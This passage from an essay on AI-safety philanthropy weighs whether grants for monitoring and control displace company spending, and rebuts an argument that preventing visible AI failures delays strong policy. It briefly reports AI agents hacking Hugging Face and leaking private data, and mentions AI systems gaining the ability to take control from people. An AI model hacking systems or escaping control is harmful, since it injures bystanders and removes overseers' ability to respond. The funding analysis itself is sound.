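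In the earlier example, a gift of 120 units raised a firm's total from 100 to 120. If an incident doubles the firm's expected accident costs, the firm wants 141 units. It would buy all 141 itself without the gift and only 21 with it, so the same gift no longer raises the total.

The second part concerns fear of AI more generally. When companies neglect safety, public failures lead companies, voters and governments to demand more safety. Work that prevents visible failures also prevents this response. The writer argued that such work may add little to safety in the long run, even if no company would otherwise have done it. It could be slightly harmful if it delays a strong response, such as an international treaty, until AI systems can take control from people. From then on, a failure might leave no one able to respond, so the writer considered good controls very important at that stage.

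The writer recommended funding work that companies have little reason to pay for, including policy advocacy, ways to verify a treaty and ambitious alignment research. The writer also called the model simplified, and didn't think safety jobs at AI companies were useless.

The first part of the argument fits the evidence from OpenAI fairly well. After July, without a grant, the company put far more computing power into monitoring and moved staff to safety. A grant for an ordinary monitoring tool for OpenAI would now probably replace money the company would have spent itself. The argument applies less well to developers that have had no such scare, and to smaller companies that cannot build the tools themselves.

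The second part has a more serious problem, because incidents harm people who never agreed to be used as a warning. Hugging Face lost private data and had to repair its systems, and the next target could be a hospital. Funders can't ensure that an incident will alarm a government and still be containable.

Warnings may also fail to produce good policy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one visible incident in ten leads to a strong law. A programme that prevents ten incidents then prevents one such law, on average. It does more harm than good only if the law would have averted more harm than the ten incidents would have caused. So far the Hugging Face incident has contributed to a voluntary accord, a lawsuit and several inquiries, while the White House has continued to reject sweeping federal legislation. Five months is too short to rule out a stronger response, but the record doesn't support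 letting incidents happen in the hope of one.

A third objection is that somebody has to be ready to explain a warning when it comes. Politicians who hear only that an AI system hacked a company may not see how this differs from ordinary crime. METR and Redwood could examine the agents' reasoning within days because funders had supported them for years. Neither part of the forum argument counts against this kind of grant, because an investigation makes a failure more visible instead of preventing it, and a developer can't buy an independent account of its own conduct the way it buys software.

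Redwood's $70 million is therefore hard to classify. Redwood investigates incidents, but it is better known for research on controlling AI agents, which OpenAI now has much more reason to fund itself. To check for displacement, Coefficient Giving could ask Redwood which of its methods AI companies have begun developing at their own expense since July. It could then move its grant towards the rest.
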